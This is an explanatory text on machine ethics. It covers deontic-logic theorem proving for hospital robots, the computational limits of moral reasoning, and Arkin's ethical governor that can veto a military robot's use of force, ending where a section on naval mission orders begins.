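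A second set, $\Omega$, holds what the researchers call an ethics-free ontology. It contains the vocabulary that the code takes for granted, such as *patient* and *medication*, and general truths about time, events and actions. A third set, $\Phi_D$, holds facts about the particular place, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then searches for a proof from all three:

$$\Phi_D \cup \Phi_C \cup \Omega \vdash P$$

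The symbol $\cup$ joins the sets, and $\vdash$ means that the formulas on its left prove the one on its right. If $P$ is the statement that the robot may give a certain injection, a proof of $P$ lets the robot go ahead.

With separate sets, a hospital can revise its ethical code without changing the floor plan. But writing the ontology's definitions also requires moral decisions. For the room rule, somebody has to define *consent* and decide whether a nod counts, and whether a daughter can answer for her confused father.

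The researchers also wanted people to be able to follow the reasoning, so they chose natural deduction, a style of proof close to the way mathematicians argue. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose output few people can read. When the robot's program can't settle a question, human overseers use an interactive system to send the provers their own queries.

### Two robots in intensive care

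In the paper's example, set in 2020, which was fourteen years away when the paper was written, two robots work overnight in an intensive-care unit. R1 looks after H1, who is on life support; the staff expect to wean her off it as she regains strength. R2 looks after H2, who is in extreme pain and needs a very expensive drug.

Each robot could do one bad thing. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists (*term*). R2 could delay H2's painkiller to save the hospital money (*delay*). Let $\ominus_r P$ mean that robot $r$ ought to see to it that $P$, and let $\Delta_r P$ mean that it does see to it. The four candidate codes are then:

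| Code | In logic | In English |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | $J \to \ominus_{R1}\,\mathit{term}$ | R1 ought to end H1's life support |
| $J^*$ | $J^* \to J$ and $J^* \to \ominus_{R2}\,\mathit{delay}$ | Code $J$ applies, and R2 ought to delay H2's painkiller |
| $O$ | $O \to \ominus_{R2}\,\neg\mathit{delay}$ | R2 ought to see to it that H2's painkiller is not late |
| $O^*$ | $O^* \to O$ and $O^* \to \ominus_{R1}\,\neg\mathit{term}$ | Code $O$ applies, and R1 ought to keep H1's life support on |

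Code $J$ is a harsh form of utilitarianism, and $O$ is closer to common sense. The paper makes a small translation error in $J^*$. Its English version assigns R1 the duty to delay the drug, while its formula assigns that duty to R2, and a theorem prover would accept either version.

The researchers rank the four possible outcomes with marks instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that someone has to add up utilities:

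| | R2 gives the painkiller on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 keeps life support on** | $+!!$ (best) | $-$ (bad) |
| **R1 ends life support** | $-!$ (very bad) | $-!!$ (worst) |

The proof needs one more premise, which connects duties to deeds:

$$\ominus_r(\ominus_r P) \to \Delta_r P$$

If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that $P$, then it does see to it that $P$. The researchers call such doubled duties stringent. The codes contain only single duties, so someone must also establish that these are stringent. The paper leaves that step to people working with the interactive system.

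The prover can now take each code in turn and try to derive the best outcome.

| Code in force | What the robots do if they comply | Can the prover derive $+!!$? |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | R1 ends life support, and R2 may do either | No |
| $J^*$ | R1 ends life support, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| $O$ | R2 gives the drug on time, and R1 may do either | No |
| $O^*$ | R1 keeps life support on, and R2 gives the drug on time | Yes |

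The result for code $O$ shows the advantage of proof over testing. The best outcome is possible under $O$ because R1 may happen to leave the life support on. A trial in which it did so would look like a success, but the failed proof shows that nothing in the code stops R1 from killing its patient.

However, these queries compare whole codes before the robots start work. They do not check whether a robot may take a particular action now, a check the original proposal requires before every action.

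### Running the example on ordinary provers

Standard provers work in first-order logic, which has no operator for "ought". In first-order logic a formula can't appear inside another formula as the thing it is about, so the researchers turn duties into names of objects. They encode the duty operator as a function `o` and negation as a function `n`, and they add a predicate `T` for "is a theorem". R1's duty under $O^*$ then becomes

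`O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term)))`

The prover has no built-in rules for `o` and `n`, so engineers must add the rules of the deontic logic as further formulas. For instance, if `T` holds of "P implies Q" and of P, it also holds of Q. This approach lets them use provers that other researchers have spent decades making faster.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translated the same example into a description logic, one of the family of languages behind OWL. They first rewrote it in standard deontic logic (SDL), with atoms such as *act(ag1, term)* for the robots' actions. "It ought to be that P" becomes "P is true in every world reachable by the relation $r$", written $\forall r.P$, and "it is permitted that P" becomes $\exists r.P$. SDL's no-conflict axiom becomes the requirement that every world reaches at least one world by $r$.

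They tested whether $O^*$ guarantees the best outcome by using a prover to check whether the rules, $O^*$ and "it is permitted that the best outcome fails" could all be true together. The prover showed that they could not, so $O^*$ does guarantee the best outcome. The same test did not establish this guarantee for $J$, $J^*$ or $O$, in agreement with the 2006 results. A program called Hyper took 0.048 seconds once the formulas were in its input format, or about 2.6 seconds including the translation. Pellet, a standard description-logic reasoner, took about 2.5 seconds. A hospital could translate its ethical code before the shift, so Hyper's shorter time better indicates the delay at the bedside, at least for a code this small.

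The translation has two drawbacks. SDL has no operator for agents, so the robot's identity appears only in an atom's name. The conclusion is also weaker than Furbach and colleagues suggest when they write that the best outcome will come to pass. Their test covers only the worlds in which everyone does what they ought, so it proves that the best outcome *ought* to come about. Bringsjord and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion by assuming that the robots carry out their stringent duties, but ensuring that they do is most of the engineering problem in a real hospital.

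Both papers demonstrate only reasoning. Neither example includes a camera observing a patient or a motor moving. The staff expect to wean H1 from life support, so reducing it will sometimes be the correct treatment. That may involve the same turn of a dial as *term*, which differs in being unauthorised and part of a plan to take her organs. A real R1 would need a program that could tell these cases apart, whereas the proof assumes the action has already been classified.

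### The room rule as a set of premises

With $e$, $c$, $m$ and $w$ again standing for entry, *consent*, *emergency* and wrongful entry, and $l$ for "the robot leaves within 30 seconds", the room rule for robot $r$ becomes:

$$\begin{aligned}
(\neg c \land \neg m) &\to \ominus_r \neg e\\
c &\to \neg\ominus_r \neg e\\
m &\to \neg\ominus_r \neg e\\
w &\to \ominus_r\, l
\end{aligned}$$

The second line adds permission to enter with consent. The ward's policy only forbids entering without consent, though any nurse would understand that the robot may enter with consent. A robot that must prove an action permissible can't rely on that understanding, so it needs a premise permitting each ordinary activity on the ward, including driving down the corridor.

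If a patient says yes, the program adds $c$ to the domain facts and the prover derives permission to enter. If the consent button is broken and the alarm system is offline, the program cannot determine whether $c$ or $m$ is true. It can then prove neither that entry is forbidden nor that it is permissible, so the robot stays outside. A filter that blocked only provably forbidden actions would let it in. Requiring proof protects privacy here, but it also keeps the robot from reaching a patient who has collapsed unnoticed.

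This encoding captures the deadline less well, because $l$ is a single atom and doesn't represent how many seconds remain. The general method allows an ontology with times and arithmetic, so an author could write the deadline out in full, but this would require a more expressive logic. Proof search can also make the robot miss the deadline. A robot in the wrong room needs a proof before it may drive out, so if the prover takes 40 seconds to find one, the robot breaks the 30-second rule while it waits.

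### Expressiveness against speed

Bringsjord and colleagues list speed among the main threats to their method. The logics they recommend must be encoded in first-order logic, and they admit that proofs in it will take time. But they expect the code, the ontology and the domain facts together to come to no more than about four million formulas, and they say programs could already reason over sets of that size quickly enough.

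The number of formulas is a poor guide to the difficulty, however. A large database of room numbers may be easy to search, while a few axioms can describe a computation that never ends. The kind of sentence that the language allows matters more. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2024, collects the known results. Some of them are:

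| Language | What it adds | Worst case for a general solver |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | "And", "or" and "not" over a fixed list of atoms | NP-complete: every known method can take exponential time |
| Basic modal logic, on which SDL builds | Operators that can stand for duty and permission | PSPACE-complete: memory needs stay moderate, but known methods can take exponential time |
| Propositional dynamic logic | What an action or a program brings about | EXPTIME-complete: no method avoids exponential time |
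| First-order logic | "All" and "some" over any domain | Undecidable |

Exponential time means that each addition to the problem can multiply the work. Small differences between logics can also determine whether they are decidable. The logic of agents in the hospital example is decidable, but Stenseke reports that satisfiability is undecidable for a fragment of the same family, which logicians use to build deontic logics of agency. A designer therefore has to check whether the exact version used is decidable.

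Slides by Bringsjord and Giancola show how Bringsjord's laboratory later tried to combine speed and expressiveness by stacking several reasoners. A very fast, shallow layer first decides whether a situation needs ethical reasoning at all. If it does, the next layer looks for a similar past case. If that fails, the system uses the slow but expressive deontic cognitive event calculus. A still richer logic above that can handle counterfactuals. This design saves time on routine decisions but makes the system depend heavily on its crudest layer. If that layer classifies an unauthorised change to a ventilator as routine, the more capable layers never evaluate it.

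### Why a missing proof is hard to recognise

Validity in first-order logic is semi-decidable, which means that a program can confirm that any valid formula is valid but can't always determine that an invalid one isn't. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its symbols, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid formula has a proof. A program can therefore list all possible proofs, beginning with the shortest, until it finds one for the formula. If the formula isn't valid, the program may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can avoid this in every case.

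A second program can help by searching for a counter-model, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For code $O$, a counter-model is a night on which R2 gives the drug and R1 ends life support. Stenseke explains that in propositional dynamic logic, if the search for a proof and the search for a counter-model run side by side, one of them must eventually succeed. First-order logic as a whole has no such guarantee, because some formulas that aren't valid have only infinite counter-models, which a search through finite situations never finds.

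After ten seconds without a proof, a robot may be unable to determine whether the action is impermissible or the proof is merely long. Even in a decidable logic, the guarantee of an answer doesn't usefully limit how long it takes. In a workshop paper, Stenseke (2022) notes that a correct answer may come too late to matter for a vehicle about to collide or a robotic surgeon with a patient in critical care.

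### A moral question no program can always answer

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that a robot could not get every answer right even with unlimited time, and they construct a case to prove it.

An engineer with a criminal past delivers software that controls a railway switch. Workers are repairing one of the tracks, and she may have hidden a sequence of signals in the software that would send a train into them. A guard robot has her complete source code. It must keep her in custody if the software could ever do this and eventually release her if it could not. The scenario has no randomness or missing information, and it is set up so that one of the two choices is right.

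The proof uses Turing's halting problem. No program can take every other program, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop. The engineer even promises that her software always finishes quickly, which rules out endless loops, but this doesn't help the robot:

1. Take any program $B$ and input $y$, where someone wants to know whether $B$ ever stops.
2. Write switch software $A$ that accepts any string of signals. If the string has $n$ symbols, $A$ simulates the first $n$ steps of $B$ on $y$.
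3. If $B$ stops within those steps, $A$ sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise $A$ leaves the switch alone.
4. $A$ always finishes in time roughly proportional to $n$. But some string makes it dangerous exactly when $B$ eventually stops.

A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A robot could instead test the software on longer and longer strings, and it would eventually catch any guilty engineer. But if the software is harmless, the tests may never end, and the innocent engineer stays in custody.

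The mathematics is sound, but its consequences for robots are narrower than they may seem. The theorem shows that no single program judges *all* switch software correctly. It doesn't identify any particular controller that a robot must get wrong, and Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. The construction also needs unlimited memory. A real controller with $k$ bits of memory has at most $2^k$ internal states, so a checker could in principle examine them all. That is about a million states for 20 bits, but for a single kilobyte the number has more than 2,400 digits. For most real devices, the problem is therefore decidable but infeasible to solve.

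The main philosophical disagreement is about what "right" means. Englert and colleagues stipulate that the robot acts morally only if its verdict matches a fact about the software, however hard that fact is to discover. Most legal codes don't demand this of a guard. A code might require release after 48 hours unless there is evidence of sabotage, and a robot with a clock could follow it. If the robot released a saboteur, anyone who judges actions by the evidence available at the time could still say it did the right thing, but someone who judges them by their results would not.

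The argument is more troubling for anyone who promises to inspect arbitrary robot software and certify that it will behave ethically. Englert and colleagues recommend that producers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine, even when finding it took years. The innocent engineer could go home as soon as the robot had checked her proof. Englert and colleagues also warn that a government might excuse a war crime committed by its weapons as a "provably unavoidable" exception. The theorem would not support that excuse, because people can still keep robots away from decisions that robots can't make reliably.

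*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) applies the halting problem to moral agency. It imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that must decide whether an action has a moral property, consistently with all of its earlier commitments. The paper argues that machines which learn their principles from cases can't be full moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to make new decisions in every scenario. For an engineer, much depends on the language in which the commitments are written. If they are propositional formulas over ten atoms, a program can always finish checking a new verdict against them, because there are only 1,024 combinations of truth values. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a moral agent must also handle situations those atoms can't describe, but a delivery robot can follow a ward's policy without being a full moral agent.

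### The cost of finding the best action

Even when every question is decidable, finding the morally best course of action can take too long. Stenseke first supposes that an oracle immediately gives the robot the moral value of any plan. The robot can then easily find the best single action by querying the oracle about each one and choosing the action with the highest value.

Plans that combine actions are harder, because the value of two actions together can differ from the sum of their separate values. Two drugs may each help a patient but harm her when combined. With $n$ possible actions there are $2^n - 1$ combinations, and if order matters, the number of plans grows roughly like $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. With 20 actions, a computer that evaluated a million plans a second would need about one second for the combinations and about 210,000 years for the ordered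 plans. A real robot also has no oracle, and Stenseke reports that computing exact probabilities in a general network of causes is itself intractable.

Stenseke concludes that it is impossible to build perfect moral machines, meaning ones that always find the best solution to the problems that moral theories pose. His conclusion is convincing for those machines, but it is less worrying for the ward, because the room rule doesn't require the best possible delivery. Whether the robot may enter depends on three atoms, so there are only eight cases, and an engineer can work them all out beforehand. Stenseke also says that his results may have limited relevance to many practical systems, and that an analysis of a self-driving car's moral competence offers little insight unless it starts from that car's abilities.

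Comparisons between whole ethical theories also depend on how researchers turn each theory into a computing problem. The earlier paper *On the computational complexity of action evaluations* defined a condition that each theory's evaluation must satisfy. It found that hedonism takes less computation than consequentialism or deontologism, which it placed in equivalent complexity classes. But a deontological code can be as simple as a list of banned actions, which a robot could check in a fraction of a second. It can also require rules that every rational agent would accept, and Stenseke finds that computing such rules leads to intractable problems in game theory.

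### What to do when no proof arrives

Designers can restrict the language, giving up some expressiveness so that answers always come in time. Stenseke cites a 2013 defeasible deontic logic that handles both weak and strong permission in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the code. Its duties and permissions can apply only to single atoms and their negations. That is enough for most of the room rule, but not for a code that refers to a patient's beliefs about the robot's intentions.

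**A robot can also limit its planning horizon** by considering only short plans. With the same 20 actions, there are about two million ordered plans of up to five steps, which the computer above could evaluate in two seconds. But the robot would miss a harm at step six. Proof searches can have a similar limit. If the prover finds no proof within a fixed time, the robot treats the action as not proven permissible, even though a proof may exist.

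Bringsjord and colleagues require a robot to consult people when its program reaches no verdict, and to suspend its behaviour while they decide. Staff can notice facts that the formulas omit, and they have the authority to settle an unclear case. They may have no special power to solve undecidable problems, and Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could do better than their robot. Because staff take time to arrive, especially at night, when the two robots in the example are on duty, the robot still needs something to do while it waits.

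**Refuse by default.** A robot that can't prove an action permissible could do nothing. This is a sensible default when inaction preserves a safe state and the patient can wait, but the intensive-care example shows that inaction isn't always safe. If R1 can't prove that it may disconnect H1, it does nothing and she stays alive. If R2 can't prove that it may give H2 the painkiller, it also does nothing, and the result is *delay*, which codes $O$ and $O^*$ forbid.

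| No proof that the robot may... | What happens if it does nothing | A safer default |
|---|---|---|
| disconnect life support | The patient stays on life support | Wait for a person |
| give a painkiller that is due | The patient stays in pain | Call a nurse at once, and call again if nobody comes |
| drive out of a room it entered wrongly | It breaks the duty to leave | Leave slowly by the route it used to enter |
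| enter a room where someone may have collapsed | The patient may die | Raise the alarm from the doorway |
| release the suspected engineer | She may stay in custody forever | Release her at a fixed time unless there is evidence of sabotage |

The people who write the code should choose these defaults for each kind of action and prove them permissible before the shift begins, when there is time for a long search. The robot can then use a default immediately while it looks for a proof that a better action is permissible. But a default that was safe when the staff approved it can become dangerous if the situation changes, for example if another patient has fallen and is lying behind the robot, blocking its way out.

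## A governor that can veto the use of force

An armed robot that does nothing when it is unsure will usually cause less harm than a hospital robot that withholds a painkiller. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made inaction the default in his ethical governor, a program that can block a robot's decision to fire. He published the design in 2007, and by 2009 his laboratory had a prototype, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The governor enforces the laws of war, which apply in every conflict, and the rules of engagement, which are orders about when and where forces may fire on a particular mission.

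Arkin hypothesised that robots could eventually behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan point out in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot has no need to plead self-defence, so its designers can make it put civilians' lives above its own survival. Arkin's claims for the system itself were modest. The summary of the 2007 report, which Schneier (2008) quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

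### A filter in front of the actuators

The governor sits between the behavioural controller, which chooses the robot's next action, and the actuators, which carry it out. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor examines only the controller's output, so engineers can add it to a robot without redesigning the rest.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, define $P$ as the set of all the robot's possible responses and $P_{l\text{-}unethical}$ as the set of lethal responses that are unethical. The robot must never execute a response $\rho$ from the unethical set. As a function, the governor is

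$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } \rho \in P_{l\text{-}unethical} \\ \rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the null response. In the prototype, this means that the aircraft holds its fire and continues its mission. The governor also reports the constraint behind the veto to the robot's planner and operator, so that they can try something else. In Arkin and colleagues' later account, it may also replace the unethical response with an acceptable one.

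The definition covers only lethal responses, so a robot that films prisoners or drives through a crop field never triggers a veto. It also treats the null response as acceptable in every situation, so a robot satisfies the formula even if it holds its fire while the enemy kills soldiers it could have defended.

### How the governor stores a rule

The constraints, not the formula, specify which lethal responses are unethical. Each constraint is a record with the fields below. The example comes from the prototype.

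| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission | Active |
| Brief description | Gives the operator a label | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | States the law or order in words | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
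| Class | Groups rules by principle, such as discrimination or proportionality, to set the order of evaluation | None given |
| Logical form | States a condition that a program can evaluate | `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` |

A target is "discriminated" when the robot has identified what it is. The full description in the example bans attacks on cultural property, but the logical form bans attacks on any discriminated target near cultural property. It therefore forbids attacking an enemy tank parked beside a museum, even if the robot could hit the tank without damaging the museum. This error makes the robot more cautious, but an operator who read only the description would not expect the restriction.

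The formula also contains no operator for duty. The type field determines what the program does when the formula is true. If the type is a prohibition, the program blocks the shot. Arkin's design calls for deontic logic here, but the prototype used propositional logic. Arkin and colleagues later describe the requirement as first-order predicate logic. They argue that the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid, and that deontic logic would suit healthcare better.

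The logic is simple enough that once every atom has a truth value, the program only has to evaluate each formula. This always finishes, whereas the hospital robots had to search for a proof. But the program can't derive a new duty from old ones or represent a duty that depends on another being violated.

The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory because they rarely change, and any edit there requires two-key permission. It stores the rules of engagement in short-term memory because they change with each mission. An officer can therefore write orders for the next flight without touching the rule that protects hospitals. Long-term memory holds only prohibitions, so the laws of war can stop the robot from firing but never require it to fire. All obligations come from the rules of engagement.

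### From a proposed shot to a verdict

Each time the controller proposes an action, the governor goes through the same cycle:

1. An evidence generator combines sensor data, mission data and the proposed action into assertions, such as "the target is in the kill zone". It writes them on a shared list called the blackboard.
2. The governor fetches the active constraints from both memories.
3. It checks that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that someone has accepted responsibility, that military necessity exists, and that the identification of the target is certain enough.
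4. It evaluates the prohibitions, and all of them must be false.
5. It evaluates the obligations, and at least one of them must be true.
6. It searches for a way to attack that causes an acceptable amount of collateral damage.
7. A gate in front of the actuators lets the shot through if every check has succeeded.

If a target that the robot identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. With prohibitions $F_1, \dots, F_m$ and obligations $B_1, \dots, B_n$, steps 4 to 6 amount to

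$$\mathit{mayFire} \leftrightarrow (\neg F_1 \land \dots \land \neg F_m) \land (B_1 \lor \dots \lor B_n) \land \mathit{proportionate}.$$

The robot therefore has permission to fire only when it has an obligation to fire. If the commander writes no obligations, the middle bracket is false and the robot can't fire. Standard deontic logic also has optional actions, but the governor makes no lethal action optional.

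Arkin and colleagues chose this to make responsibility traceable. Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator each obligation in plain words, with related cases from the news. The operator must accept the obligations one at a time, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and then type their name. If the robot kills someone, investigators can find the obligation that justified the shot and the person who accepted it.

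Although these constraints are called obligations, in practice they work like strong permissions. The governor acts only on proposals from the controller, so no obligation can make the robot fire if the controller never proposes an attack. A true prohibition also overrides every obligation, because the program evaluates prohibitions first.

### Proportionality as a table

When an obligation is true, the program starts with the most effective weapon for the target. It considers every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards those that violate a prohibition. For the remaining positions it estimates casualties and damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the lowest estimate. It then checks whether that much damage is acceptable for a target of this importance:

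| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the robot may cause |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High, the top category |

If the damage is too high, the program tries a less powerful weapon, and if it runs out of weapons to try, the robot doesn't fire. For the demonstration, Arkin's team invented the values in the table and the figures for each weapon's effects. A person assigns the level of military necessity.

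The order of the checks gives prohibitions absolute priority over amounts, as many ethical codes require. A hospital remains protected even from an attack on a target at level 5. Nearby civilians have weaker protection, because only the table limits accidental deaths, and at level 5 it sets no limit.

Arkin based this part of the design on Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. Walzer argues that soldiers must actively try to reduce civilian casualties, not merely avoid intending them. The published search procedure doesn't fully meet this requirement, because it stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable. If the strongest weapon would kill one bystander, which the table allows, the program never checks the weaker weapons, even if one of them could destroy the target without killing anyone.

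### Two simulated missions

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft ordered to engage enemy forces inside marked kill zones. They set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. The targets had a military necessity of 2, which allows only low collateral damage.

In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The team modelled this loosely on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a Taliban group at a funeral. The blackboard receives assertions that the target is identified, in the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The cultural prohibition therefore applies, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

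In the other scenario, an enemy convoy drives between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. At first, no prohibition applies, and there is an obligation to engage enemy convoys. The search rejects a release position that would damage the hospital and others that would damage the apartment building. It then selects one that spares both buildings but might kill someone in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

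That result depends on someone deciding that a death in the taxi counts as low collateral damage. The two scenarios also treat nearness differently. Being close to a landmark is enough to protect the fighters in the cemetery, but the convoy passes the prohibition check even though it is close to a hospital. The hospital matters only later, when the program checks where the weapon will land. Whoever writes the atoms makes these choices, perhaps without noticing.

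*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), Arkin's final report to the Army Research Office, counts testing among the project's completed goals. The tests showed that the program could apply its constraints to facts it received. Arkin's team did not measure error rates, so the tests do not show how often the governor would permit an unlawful attack or veto a lawful one.

### Overrides and violations

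The same project surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Arkin reports that 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, while 56% found it unacceptable for such a robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The governor's veto is a form of refusal, but operators may be able to override it.

Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's verdict and the operator's override with an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so an override turns a refusal into permission and permission into a refusal. One operator can stop an attack immediately, but enabling fire against the governor's verdict takes two people, and the system notifies legal authorities.

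Taken literally, the exclusive "or" can let the robot fire after both the operator and the governor have decided against it. Suppose the governor permits an attack and an operator cancels it because she has seen children on the road. The governor's sensors then detect the children, and it withdraws its permission. If her override is still set, it is now the only true input, so the robot is permitted to fire. The two-person rule prevents this only if the software records which change each override was meant to make. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that enables fire, so that the system can err only by not firing.

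A separate program, the ethical adaptor, responds when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. It keeps a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, although they don't claim that the robot feels anything. As the number rises during a mission, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first. At a set maximum, it loses the use of all its weapons until people have reviewed what happened.

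In their example, an attack kills two civilians and damages a building when the robot had predicted neither. With the weights they chose, and before a threshold and any criticism from operators enter the calculation, this adds

$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

points towards a maximum of 100. The two deaths contribute 2 points inside the bracket, the unexpected level of civilian casualties 50, and the unexpected damage to the building 25. The factor of 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. On a more important mission it would be smaller, so the same deaths would restrict the robot less. The weights are arbitrary placeholders, but any real version would need someone to choose them.

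The adaptor makes another violation less likely, but it doesn't give the robot a contrary-to-duty obligation like the one in the room rule. The adaptor doesn't require the robot to call a medic for the people it has injured.

### Whether the robot can know the facts

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Briggs objected that the ethical reasoners of the time, including Arkin's, assumed the robot already had the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Even a perfect reasoner gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong.

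Briggs illustrates the problem with an imagined robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because it has no rule connecting "go straight" with the collapse of the tower. A programmer can add one, but then has to account for a tower hidden behind another, or one that falls onto its neighbour. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without considering all of them.

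The operator can also lie to the robot, telling it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. If the designers make the robot trust its own sensors, he can claim instead that the owner has given him the tower. If they make it disbelieve everyone who has given it an unethical order, it becomes useless to an honest person who mixed up two towers. Briggs concludes that the robot must be able to infer what people believe and intend.

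Arkin's 2009 design already addressed this problem in part. For each object it detects, the perception system supplies a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is a class such as "combatant" and $\lambda$ is the system's certainty. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold $\tau$ for each class. If the threshold for a combatant is 95% and the robot is 85% certain that an object is a combatant, it may not engage, though it can move to get a better view.

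Thresholds help when the robot's confidence scores reflect its uncertainty, but they have to be set differently for each class. A high threshold for "combatant" makes the robot less likely to fire, while a high threshold for "surrendering" is dangerous because the robot would not treat a 60% chance that a soldier has raised his hands as a surrender. Thresholds also don't help with objects the robot has missed. If the sensors never detect a hospital, no assertion about it reaches the blackboard, so the prohibition evaluates to false and the shot can go ahead. A later section reports measurements of how such perception errors affect a robot arm that follows rules.

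Thresholds also do not address the soda-can robot's mistakes, since the robot could see the red tower clearly. The governor does predict consequences for one kind of action, because it estimates the damage from each release position. An operator could still defeat it by giving it false information about what is inside a building.

Arkin agrees that perception is the hard part. He told an interviewer, Ubois, that the law is clear about what is acceptable and that the hard part is seeing through the fog of war. Arkin and colleagues concede that, in most situations, current technology can't identify targets accurately enough. They expect robots to surpass people eventually, thanks to faster processing, more kinds of sensors and data from many vantage points. Briggs accepts that robots need ethical reasoners. But until perception is good enough, the governor can't ensure lawful conduct, because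 a prohibition protects only the people and buildings that the robot recognises.

### After the prototype

*Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department intended to use the system. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the project ended around 2010 and that he never intended the prototype for use in the field. He thought nobody could yet capture all the laws of war in a machine. He proposed writing only the rules relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building, and keeping such robots out of counter-insurgency, where their behaviour would be harder to predict.

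The governor's main successor in Arkin's work was a governor for a care robot. Early Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, and carers who no longer see the usual expressions may grow distant. Arkin's group and Tufts University designed an "intervening" governor that watches the patient and carer and steps in if, for example, one starts to yell or leaves the room. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides. When Weng interviewed Arkin, the group was testing it with people aged 50 or older and had not yet reached Parkinson's patients. This governor has to start actions itself, whereas the military one only blocked or adjusted actions that the controller had proposed.

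### The room rule as governor constraints

To apply the governor to the hospital ward, an engineer would treat entering a room as the action that needs approval. The constraints might be:

| Type | Memory | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Long-term | `EnteringRoom AND NOT Consent AND NOT Emergency` |
| Obligation | Short-term | `DeliveryDueInRoom` |
| Obligation | Short-term | `Emergency` |

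If the patient consents and a delivery is due, the prohibition is false, an obligation is true, and the robot may enter. If the consent button is broken and there is no alarm, the prohibition is true and the robot stays out. Here, unlike in the case of the undetected hospital, missing information protects the patient, because the rule bans entry in the absence of consent. Nurses could read the constraint descriptions, and after a refusal the robot could show them which constraint had applied.

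The ward's policy permits the robot to enter in an emergency, but a governor constraint can only be a prohibition or an obligation. The table therefore lists a duty to enter, which the ward never imposed. This does little harm, since the governor can't make the robot carry out the duty. The code is also stricter than the policy because the robot needs an obligation to enter a room. If it has no delivery for that room, it must stay outside even if the patient invites it in.

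The governor handles the duty to leave within 30 seconds worst. Its constraints can't express elapsed time, and it recomputes its evidence in each cycle, so another program would have to remember that the robot entered wrongly. Even with that information, the governor couldn't make the robot leave. An engineer could prohibit staying after a wrongful entry, but the governor would enforce the prohibition by replacing "stay" with the null response, which would keep the robot where it was. The planner might react to the veto by choosing to leave, and the plans for the naval missions in the next section include such branches. Arkin's later version could replace "stay" with "leave", provided that an engineer had defined leaving as the acceptable alternative and checked that the robot wouldn't run over a nurse coming in.

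## Naval missions with ethical branches

Arkin's governor can stop an action, but it depends on other software to propose a better one. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School instead writes ethical constraints into a vehicle's mission orders, along with what the vehicle should do when it is about to violate one. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes an unmanned submarine following an enemy submarine that illegally enters a marine preserve. Depending on its orders, the vehicle either abandons the mission and returns to base or asks a commander to decide.

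Military crews already carry out orders under rules of engagement without first working out a moral theory. The group follows this practice by adding the same kind of constraints to a robot's orders.

### Three levels of command

The vehicle's software copies the chain of command on a submarine:

| Level | On a crewed submarine | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The commanding officer | Chooses the next goal, such as searching an area |
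| Tactical | The officers on watch | Carries out the goal, for example by planning a search pattern, and keeps a model of the surroundings |
| Execution | Junior crew members | Moves the rudders and diving planes and runs the engine |

The strategic level does not represent position or continuous time. It starts a goal and waits for the tactical level to report how the goal ended.

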